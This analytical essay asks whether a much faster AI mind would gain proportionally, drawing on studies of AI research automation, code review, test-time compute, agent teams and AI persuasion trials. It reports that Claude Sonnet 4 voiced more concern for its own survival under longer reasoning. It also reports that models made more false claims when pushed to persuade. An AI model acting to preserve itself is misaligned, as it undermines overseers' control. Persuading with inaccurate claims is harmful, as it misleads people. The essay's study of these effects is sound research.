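After four years, the machines would have gone through infinitely many generations and become infinitely fast. Physics would stop the process somewhere, but the argument suggests that machines could reach that limit within a few years. Chalmers distinguished this growth in speed from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation designs a smarter one. Either could happen without the other, though he thought they would work especially well together.

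The sum assumes that designing a computer is all thinking. If each generation also needs a fixed calendar delay d for manufacture and testing, the first n generations take

4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n × d

years. The first part never exceeds 4, but the second part grows without limit, so the speed never becomes infinite.

| Fixed delay per generation | Time to reach a million-fold speedup | Speedup after ten years |
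|---|---|---|
| None | just under 4 years | no limit |
| 3 months | 9 years | 17 million |
| 1 year | 24 years | 64 |

Chipmakers take roughly three months to turn a blank silicon wafer into finished chips, and years to build a new factory. Once thinking time is negligible, a three-month delay still allows speed to double about four times a year, far faster than computers have ever improved. If the delay were a year, people could follow the process and respond to it. The doublings would again all fit within a finite time if each generation also halved the delay, but the machines would then have to make chips in weeks, then days, then hours. Some manufacturing steps, such as depositing layers of atoms and heating them, have minimum times that depend on chemistry.

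### Whether AI research has to wait for computers

AI companies can avoid waiting for new chips by improving their software, since a better training method runs on the chips they already own. But researchers have to test each method by training models with it, which takes time on machines that other experiments also need. People who expect automated AI research to bring rapid progress disagree with sceptics mainly over how much this shortage of computing power would limit that progress.

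In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question by imagining a company slower than today's. They compare three companies with the same total computing power but very different workforces.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
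| Their quality | nobody above today's median | like a leading AI company | all world-class |
| Total computing power | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it replaces its staff with 200,000 AIs, each working 50 times faster than a person. Greenblatt's factor of 50 includes a threefold gain from working round the clock rather than from faster thought.

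Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp with the same computing power. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its own year. He argues that anyone who agrees should also expect a large gain from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, because the differences in speed and staff are at least as great. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times faster than NormalCorp. Davidson and Houlden's formula, which allows for scarce computing power and duplicated work, gives a similar factor of 23 for 50 times the speed and 50 times the staff. Both results depend on judgement, so their agreement is only mild support for them.

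AutomatedCorp would be extremely short of computing power by present standards. NormalCorp has 2,500 H100s for each employee, or 60,000 chip-hours for each day of one person's thinking. AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its chips to run the AI researchers themselves, which leaves 40 for each AI. A subjective day lasts 29 minutes, so each AI gets only 19 chip-hours per subjective day, about 3,000 times less. These researchers would have to spend most of their time on theory, careful planning and very small experiments. Greenblatt points out that they would also learn more from small experiments than researchers do now, because with better methods AutomatedCorp could train something like GPT-4 in a week on 100 H100s.

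The comparison works only if gaining speed helps as much as losing it hurts. Greenblatt considers a farmer who needs land and water. With a hundredth of the water the harvest would fail, but a hundred times as much would barely improve it. AI companies might be in the same position today if they have already balanced their spending on staff and chips. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because researchers have kept making progress over the past twelve years while increasing the computing power they use more than ten-million-fold. One reader replied that the scarce resource is experiments at close to the largest scale, whose number has not grown in the same way. Another thought that SlowCorp would fail partly because today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips, and that a field with slower researchers would have developed methods that suited them.

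Greenblatt answers the general worry about symmetry by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. Sceptics among them could use the same argument to doubt that speeding up would help, but they would be wrong, because we think faster and do get more done. Unless there is some reason to think that returns collapse at exactly our speed, we should expect our own sceptics to be wrong too.

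This is a good argument against a sudden ceiling just above human speed, but a much weaker one for a million-fold speedup, which is equivalent to about three and a half successive fifty-fold speedups. Greenblatt accepts that in some extreme limit researchers would have done all the useful theory, would already know which experiments to run, and would just be waiting for them to finish. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. He thinks we might find out through experiments that vary the amount of labour, but probably not by arguing from how AI research works today.

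### Records from software companies

Programming is a good place to look for the share of time spent waiting in real work, because software needs no factory and programmers have used AI heavily for several years. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the activity of developers who adopted AI tools with that of similar developers in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives their combined effect on successive stages of the work.

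| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers produced 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for too little of the other, with zero meaning not at all. If A is the amount AI produces, H is the human effort, both start at 1 and they matter equally, then at this elasticity

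output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling A raises output by 21%, and making A unlimited raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law for a task that is half thinking has the same form, with exponents of −1 (an elasticity of 0.5), but gives a gain of 33% from doubling speed and 100% from unlimited speed. So the estimate implies that AI's gains in software level off even sooner than Amdahl's law would suggest. A possible reason is that under Amdahl's law, a worker who finishes one step early can start the next, whereas producing more code doesn't give reviewers more time to check it.

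Users may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new applications has risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any. Either the extra applications are poor or users need time to find them, and the data don't show which.

The study has some weaknesses. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, most of the data comes from public projects, and release counts don't capture any improvement in what each release contains. The bottleneck may be temporary. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, the researchers expect better AI to take over some of the later stages.

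In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. The company's chief technology officer had announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. In April 2026, pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times the earlier level. After adjusting for company-wide changes, the researchers attribute a factor of about 1.46 to AI, but they warn that its exact size is uncertain because the tools were not assigned at random.

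The number of pull requests had meanwhile grown 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The company responded mainly by changing how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

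The share of time spent waiting at this company was therefore partly a choice. People shortened the wait by checking less, much as Critch's defenders predicted competition would push them to do. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But many defects would not lead to a reversal, especially those nobody has found yet, and a company that reviews less carefully is less likely to find them.

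Other organisations seem to be under the same pressure. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity. In its 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer and the teams completed only 21% more tasks. Reviewers are now using AI to keep up. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand changes or guide their review, and 13% to 23% let it generate review comments on its own.

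AI companies have an unusually strong reason to remove these bottlenecks. Fortune (2026), citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review is now the constraint there, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. If writing code were half the work of AI research, doing it eight times faster would make the research as a whole only 1.8 times faster.

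In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". These are a company's statements about its own product, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Still, an eightfold increase in code without a dramatic acceleration is what one would expect if staff spent most of their remaining time choosing problems, waiting for experiments and checking results. Better models could take over the choosing and much of the checking, but the experiments would still need time on the company's chips.

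## Experiments on what more thinking time buys

A fast mind can use its speed to reach the same answer sooner or to think longer about each problem within the same deadline. The extra thinking is useful only if answers keep improving with more thought. Researchers can test this on machines by changing only how long the same system thinks.

### Search time in board games

Chess programs look ahead from the current position, and a tester can stop them after any number of positions. Players' strength is usually given on the Elo scale, where a difference of Δ points predicts the stronger player's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

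expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small neural network to play chess and measured its strength with different amounts of search. In each search, the program follows a promising line of play to a position it has not yet examined, and the network estimates who is winning. With no search, the program plays the move the network rates highest.

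| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The last tenfold increase in searches added about 41 rating points per doubling, compared with 141 for the increase from 100 to 1,000. Each rating comes from only 100 games, and ratings against a second opponent differ by up to 128 points, but the gains also shrink against that opponent. Going from one look at the position to 100,000 searches takes about 17 doublings, close to the 20 in a millionfold increase. The total gain is nearly 1,600 points, enough for an expected score above 99.9% against the version that does not search.

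How much extra time helps depends heavily on the starting point. In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller, who tests chess engines, played Komodo 9.3, already a very strong program, against itself. He gave one side twice as much time as the other and ran 3,000 games at each setting. Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics* reports that going from 10 to 20 seconds per game added 144 rating points, and the following doublings added 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51. The share of draws rose from 49% to 77% as the time increased.

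In *Doubling of time control*, the forum thread about the test, one contributor calculated that the gains add up to 766 points for 256 times as much thinking. Another fitted a curve that levels off at about 863 points. On that curve, the first eight doublings provide most of the benefit, and the next twelve, which bring the total to about a million times as much thinking, add fewer than 100 points. The curve is only an extrapolation, and Kai Laskos, who had made similar predictions in the thread, later withdrew his general claims about gains per doubling, pointing out that the gains depend on the opponents and the opening positions. When both sides start from a balanced position and rarely make mistakes, most games are drawn, and extra strength hardly shows in the score.

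Data from longer periods suggest steadier gains. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 rating points. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had expected about 200. If the 242-point rate held throughout, a million-fold increase would add about 1,450 points. But programmers also improved their methods during this period, so part of the gain came from better software rather than longer search.

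People gain from extra time as well, at least over short periods. In some tournaments on the chess site Lichess, players can choose to "berserk", which halves the time on their own clock. An analysis of these games estimated that berserking lowers a player's performance by 293 rating points in a one-minute game, 168 in a three-minute game and 155 in a five-minute game. Players often choose to do this against weaker opponents, so less careful play may explain part of the drop. The data cover only a few minutes of thought and can't show what a person would gain from a subjective year.

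### Exchanging search for training

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far extra search could replace training. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards of different sizes. On the largest board, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same strength. If that rate held indefinitely, a million-fold increase in search would have the same effect as about 126,000 times as much training. But Jones tested searches of only 1 to 512 positions, and each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve that eventually flattened.

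He also noticed that a program with twice the training computation of its opponent won about two thirds of its games. The same would happen if each player drew a number of random numbers proportional to its computation and the highest number won. This comparison helps explain how a million-fold advantage can make a win almost certain even when the winning margin is small. The tallest of a million men will almost certainly be taller than one man chosen at random, but on average only by about 35 centimetres. Being slightly better is enough to beat an opponent, but designing a working machine may require an idea that is better by a fixed amount.

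### How reasoning models use more time

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers, largely by rewarding correct final answers. It can use more test-time compute by writing a longer chain of reasoning, revising an earlier answer, or making several attempts and choosing among them. Researchers control the amount by limiting the number of tokens or selecting one of the developer's effort levels.

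In *s1* (2025), researchers added the word "Wait" to a model's reasoning when it was about to stop, which made it continue. The model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two correct answers. Extending the reasoning further ran into limits, including how much text the model could handle at once.

On easy problems, extra thought stops helping very early. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested reasoning limits from 256 to 4,096 tokens and compared the results with those at a limit of 10,000. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the benefit had levelled off by 256 tokens, or about 190 words.

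*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found a similar pattern on harder tests, though accuracy levelled off much later. Before that, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of computation, so each doubling of computation added about the same number of percentage points. The comparison is weaker evidence than a test of one model, because the 19 models differed in quality as well as in how much they wrote.

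The type of problem matters too. *GIM* (2026) tested models at several effort levels on tasks that combine different mental skills and placed the results on a common scale of ability. On the usual version of such a scale, a gain of 0.4 raises a 50% chance of answering correctly to about 60%.

| Type of task | Gain from low to medium effort | Gain from medium to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12–0.13 |
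| Quantitative reasoning | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Working within constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Logical tasks still gained more than spatial ones at the higher step. Questions about knowledge of the world also gained only 0.12 to 0.13 there, which makes sense, since a model cannot work out a fact it never learned the way it can work out a sum. The developers chose the settings, and each step may not add the same amount of computation, so we cannot tell from the table whether these gains are logarithmic.

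### What twenty doublings would add

A logarithmic curve can arise from the mix of problems. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

When a model's chance q of solving a problem on each attempt is small, it needs roughly 1/q attempts to have a good chance of solving it. Suppose a test has 100 problems with a success rate of one in ten, 100 with one in a hundred, and so on down to one in a million. Each tenfold increase in attempts then lets the model solve about another 100 problems. The benefit of a million-fold increase depends on how widely the difficulty varies. If the test had a hundred such groups of problems instead of six, the same increase would let the model solve only about six more groups.

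*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes how, in real models, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation once repeated sampling has solved the easy ones.

Suppose a model scores 50% on a test and gains two percentage points each time its thinking time doubles. Twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase, would take it to 90%. The first hundredfold increase would provide about a third of that gain, and the first thousandfold about half. If the model gained five points per doubling, it would reach 100% after ten doublings, and the test could not measure any further improvement. On problems where scores have already stopped rising with thinking time, a million times as much thought would not raise them, although a faster mind would still finish each problem sooner.

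Nobody has tested a language model over anything close to a million-fold increase in thinking time. The limits of 256 and 4,096 tokens differ only by a factor of 16. A million times 8,000 tokens is 8 billion tokens, or about 6 billion words of reasoning on one problem. A model could not read all of that at once, so its skill at keeping and consulting notes might matter more than anything these short tests measure.

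### One long attempt or many short ones

Braun's chess program also allows a clean comparison of serial and parallel thought. It can run several searches at once, but it must then pick where each one looks before the others have returned their results. With 1,000 searches per move, running 16 at a time instead of one lowered the program's rating by about 45 Elo points and finished a match roughly eleven times faster. With only 100 searches per move, the rating fell by about 235 points. Parallel searching does more damage when there are fewer searches per move because the program has much less opportunity to recover from badly chosen lines.

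Experiments on language models have produced conflicting results. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models with the same number of tokens under two arrangements. In the parallel arrangement, the model wrote several independent chains of reasoning, and the most common answer was used as the final answer. In the sequential arrangement, it wrote fewer chains, each building on its earlier attempts. Across three difficult benchmarks, the sequential arrangement did better in 95.6% of the configurations, with gains in accuracy of up to 46.7%.

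*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers asked models to revise their own answers for 40 rounds and compared this with up to ten independent solutions. For the same number of tokens, independent solutions raised coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, much more. Long revisions also use more computation per token, because the model has to take more earlier text into account.

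Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as success. Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the answers is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. That is reasonable for a computer program with reliable tests, but much less so for a medical diagnosis. A crowd of ordinary minds therefore does better when someone can easily check its answers. The benefit of sequential work also depends on how well a model revises, since a chain that repeats its first mistake adds nothing.

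Parallel attempts can be very effective when solutions are short. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) made models skip their usual reasoning and write solutions directly. Generating many of these short solutions at once and selecting one gave better results than a single full chain of reasoning, in much less time. In *s1*, a search guided by a second model that rated partial solutions did better than both majority voting and one long chain. Combining parallel and sequential thinking may therefore work better than either alone.

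Serial thought helps most clearly in long tasks where each step depends on the last. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by having Gemma 3 models vote on each step of a long task, using as many tokens as a chain of reasoning would. Voting helped only slightly, and far less than reasoning did, which fits the theory of serial work.

### Teams of agents

Agents in a team can divide a task and exchange messages as well as vote. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One kind of team combined the results of agents that worked independently. In the others, a coordinating agent assigned the work, the members discussed it among themselves, or both. A single agent got more rounds of reasoning to match the total allowed to a team.

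| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes, so the 81% gain in financial analysis is a rise in the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. Agents could examine regulatory filings, news and other evidence at the same time, and the coordinator could combine their findings. A single agent worked through the sources one by one and covered too few.

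In the Minecraft task, agents made objects from recipes. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third crafted the wall, although the first two jobs were unnecessary. The messages between agents used up reasoning that could have gone into the task.

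Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks were an exception, since a single agent scored 63% and the best team still improved on it. The Minecraft task was both highly sequential and relatively easy for one agent, so its results don't show which of the two caused the teams' losses. The statistical model in the study accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. The software and command-line results are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

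*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. Given the same number of thinking tokens, single agents did as well as teams or better, unless the researchers impaired the single agents' ability to use the text they were given. The paper concludes that many earlier successes for teams came from extra computation. The result also suggests that teams could help when there is too much text for one agent, because each agent can read part of it.

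According to the review of earlier work in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the gains from adding agents can level off or reverse as a team grows, because agents repeat one another's work, think too much alike and spend more effort on coordination. Trammell expects the same problems in research, but the experiments involve small teams on short tasks, so they cannot be used to estimate his λ for a million researchers.

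Comparing teams with single agents at equal total reasoning also ignores the time a team can save. Ten agents working at once may finish sooner than one agent doing ten times as many rounds, even if their answer is slightly worse. A team loses this advantage against a mind fast enough to take each member's turn itself. The financial team's gain might then come from how it divided the work, which a single mind could copy.

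### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More thought can also make an answer worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked how a model's answers changed as the limit on its reasoning rose, in some cases to 8,000 tokens. Extra reasoning corrected some wrong answers, but it was also associated with models abandoning correct ones.

A simple calculation can explain both effects. Suppose each round of reconsideration has a 6% chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 2% chance of spoiling a correct one. Over many rounds, the share of correct answers settles at 6/(6 + 2), or 75%, whatever it was at the start. A model that starts at 50% therefore improves, while one that starts at 80% gets worse. More than 90% of the change happens in the first 30 rounds or so, and a million further rounds would make almost no difference. To do better than 75%, the mind would have to become better at recognising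 correct answers.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for tasks on which models consistently get worse as they reason longer. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests and declined little on tasks on which larger models are known to do worse, so the researchers designed new tasks. Some of these surround an easy counting question with irrelevant numbers, and some models paid more attention to those numbers when they reasoned longer. In another task, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led models to rely more on features that had little to do with the grades.

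The researchers also ran 15 safety-related tests. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own survival when it reasoned for longer. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of what it would do, but they suggest that developers cannot assume a model will express the same preferences after long reasoning as after short. The researchers chose tasks to find harm, so their results show that longer thought can mislead a model, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

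### Reliability over long tasks

How well a model answers short questions is a poor guide to how well it would handle a project that takes months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures performance on longer work by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reported horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

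A task's length is measured by how long it takes a person, and a model may finish much sooner or later. Suppose a human-level mind could work for 16 subjective hours before its chance of success fell to half. If it ran a million times faster than a human, it would reach that point in about 0.06 seconds. The extra speed would not lengthen the 16-hour horizon, which depends on how often the mind makes mistakes and whether it notices them.

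A fast mind could retry a failed task if it could recognise the failure. Suppose its risk of failing is the same in every hour, so that its chance of success halves with each additional 16 hours of work. The table gives the average calendar time it would need to succeed if it could check each attempt only after finishing it.

| Length of task in human time | Success on one attempt | Average time to succeed at a million-fold speed |
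|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 in 2 | 0.1 seconds |
| 160 hours | 1 in 1,024 | 10 minutes |
| 320 hours | about 1 in a million | 14 days |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | about 1 in 4 × 10³⁷ | far longer than the age of the universe |

The mind would finish far sooner if it could check its work along the way. If it divided the year's work into 125 stages of 16 hours and tested each stage before continuing, it would need two attempts per stage on average and would finish in about 14 seconds. Software often allows such checks, because a programmer can test one part before writing the next. But a long philosophical argument or a political plan may contain an early mistake that nobody can detect until the end.

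A constant risk of failure is only an assumption, and real work allows for more mistakes. People make mistakes all the time on projects that last for years, but they usually notice and fix enough of them to finish. Small improvements in accuracy also have large effects on long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and no mistake can be repaired, a mind has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising the success rate to 99.9% increases that to nearly 700 steps.

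### Minds that learn as they work

In nearly all of these tests, the chess network or language model does not change while it works on a problem, so it gains no knowledge beyond what it has written down. But a mathematician who spends a year on one problem learns techniques that make her better at the next, and a human-level mind with a million subjective years would presumably do the same. A fixed model's performance could therefore plateau much earlier than a person's.

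Jones's comparison of training and search gives some idea of the difference, since training is more like learning than search is. He suggested that extra search improves play in only one position, whereas training has to improve it across all the positions a program might meet. A person who remembers what she learns from each problem gets some of the benefit of both.

Braun's network is a small example of a mind teaching itself in this way. It began with random values and no human games. The program searched for good moves, and training then adjusted the network to predict what the search had found, so the next search started from better predictions. Over two and a half days on eight chips, the network learned from 3.25 million completed games. A person who spent an hour on each would need about 370 years without sleep. The trained network had a rating of 1,658 without search, and a higher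 one with it.

This supports the idea that a fast mind could keep improving long after further thought about any one question had stopped helping. But chess is a very favourable setting, because its rules are completely known and the program could find out who had won every game without waiting for anything outside the computer.

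## Influence campaigns: trials with human audiences

Unlike Braun's chess program, a mind that wants to change people's opinions cannot learn at its own pace, because its audience reads, thinks and answers at human speed. In conversation, people usually pause for about 0.2 seconds before replying. A mind running a million times faster would have 2.3 subjective days to prepare its answer in that pause. If it sent a 200-word message, it would wait 1.6 subjective years while the other person spent 50 seconds reading it.

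Faster thinking saves little calendar time in persuasion, which Cannell thought was the fast mind's best option. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply. If the other person needs a minute to read and answer each one, a debater who wrote instantly would finish the conversation about 2.6 times as fast, and that is the most that faster thinking could gain. The chatbots in the same experiments replied in under a second, so they already had nearly all of this advantage.

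More speed would still allow more conversations at once, or more preparation for each reply. A typical conversation in the experiments had six exchanges in 14 minutes, or 140 seconds per exchange. If a mind running a million times faster than a human spent a minute and a half of thought on each reply, as the debaters did, it could keep about 1.5 million conversations going. If it spent a full subjective day on each reply, it could manage about 1,600. A million ordinary minds could also hold 1.5 million conversations, but they could not put a day's thought into a reply without making the other person wait a day. The fast mind would therefore be more persuasive than the million ordinary minds only if a day's thought produces a much more convincing reply than a minute and a half does.

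### Chatbots against expert persuaders

The UK government's AI Security Institute supported the experiments, which covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table gives each group's effect relative to this control, in points of agreement.

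| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | Chatbots' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid preparation | 9.7 | 4.1 |

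The chatbots' own effect was about 13 points. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual persuader did better than the chatbots' average once the researchers allowed for chance. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. About half of the opponents still didn't support the proposal after one conversation with a chatbot, although Cannell supposed that some message would work on anybody.

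Hackenburg and colleagues also made the chatbots wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 55 words instead of 294, which matched the debaters. The chatbots' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

This shows that the chatbots' rate of output mattered, but it doesn't show that fast thinking did. The slowed models were just as capable but sent their replies later. The researchers also changed length and delay together, so the effect of each is unknown. Some of the original lead came from the rules of the experiment, which stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer. A campaigner who could paste from a file of good paragraphs would probably have done better.

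The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by 21 pence. However, people may give away part of an unexpected bonus more readily than money they had planned to spend.

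### Facts, volume and accuracy

The chatbots seem to have won mainly by giving people more information. At full speed they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Persuaders who relied on stories or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

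*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, found similar results. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, giving each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for only telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Larger models were more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points although they were probably the same size, so the way a company finishes training a model can matter more than its size.

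People's own explanations fit these experimental results, though people are not always right about what persuaded them. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Participants who changed their minds mostly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic, which it had tailored to their particular beliefs. Those who did not change their minds often complained of too little depth or evidence.

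Hackenburg's team offers three possible reasons why more claims persuade better, and the consequences for a fast mind depend on which is right. Each claim may add a little to the effect. A long list may look like a strong case whatever it contains. Or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. In the last case, a mind that had studied the person for years might pick that argument at once and need only a few words. In the other two cases, the effect depends on the number of claims, which is limited by how fast the audience can read.

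The chatbots are already fairly close to that limit. They wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes eight minutes to read at 238 words a minute. Someone who read for all 14 minutes could take in about 3,300 words. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If that rate held, filling the other six minutes with claims would add only about two more points, and the reader would have no time to answer.

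Models become less accurate when developers push for persuasion. In the 2025 study, fact-checking showed that 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than not. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and method would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

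The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, which made it less accurate but no more convincing. False claims may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims. A mind with two subjective days before each reply could check every claim against what it knew, so it might be able to make as many without losing accuracy. But its audience would probably not notice the difference. In the 2026 experiments, the share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

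### What extra thought adds to a message

Neither study compared the same model thinking for a short time and a long time before it answered. The closest test, in 2025, gave models more computation for each reply. At every turn, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points for openly available models with only basic training in conversation, but by about 0.6 points for commercial ones. The commercial models may have gained less because their candidates were too similar for the choice to matter much.

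A mind running a million times faster than a human could choose among far more candidate replies. If persuasiveness is normally distributed across replies, the best of a million is about three times as far above the average as the best of 12. On that assumption, the gain of 2.3 points would rise to about 7, and the gain for commercial models would stay below 2. The mind would also need to recognise the best reply. The model that chose replies in the study had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations. At the study's average of nine minutes each, those conversations took almost a year of people's time, and a faster mind could not have shortened them.

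The debaters spent eight more hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. This suggests that extra preparation helps only a little, but the debaters still had to type every reply, so they may have learned more than they could use.

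Tailoring also helps surprisingly little. The 2025 study gave some models information about the participant beforehand, such as age, party, initial opinion and the reasons for it. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. All the models could respond to what people said during the conversation, as the AI in *Just the Facts* did, so the figure measures only the added benefit of having information in advance. That information also came from a short questionnaire. A fast mind could spend subjective years studying everything a person had published, but these trials do not show how much that would help.

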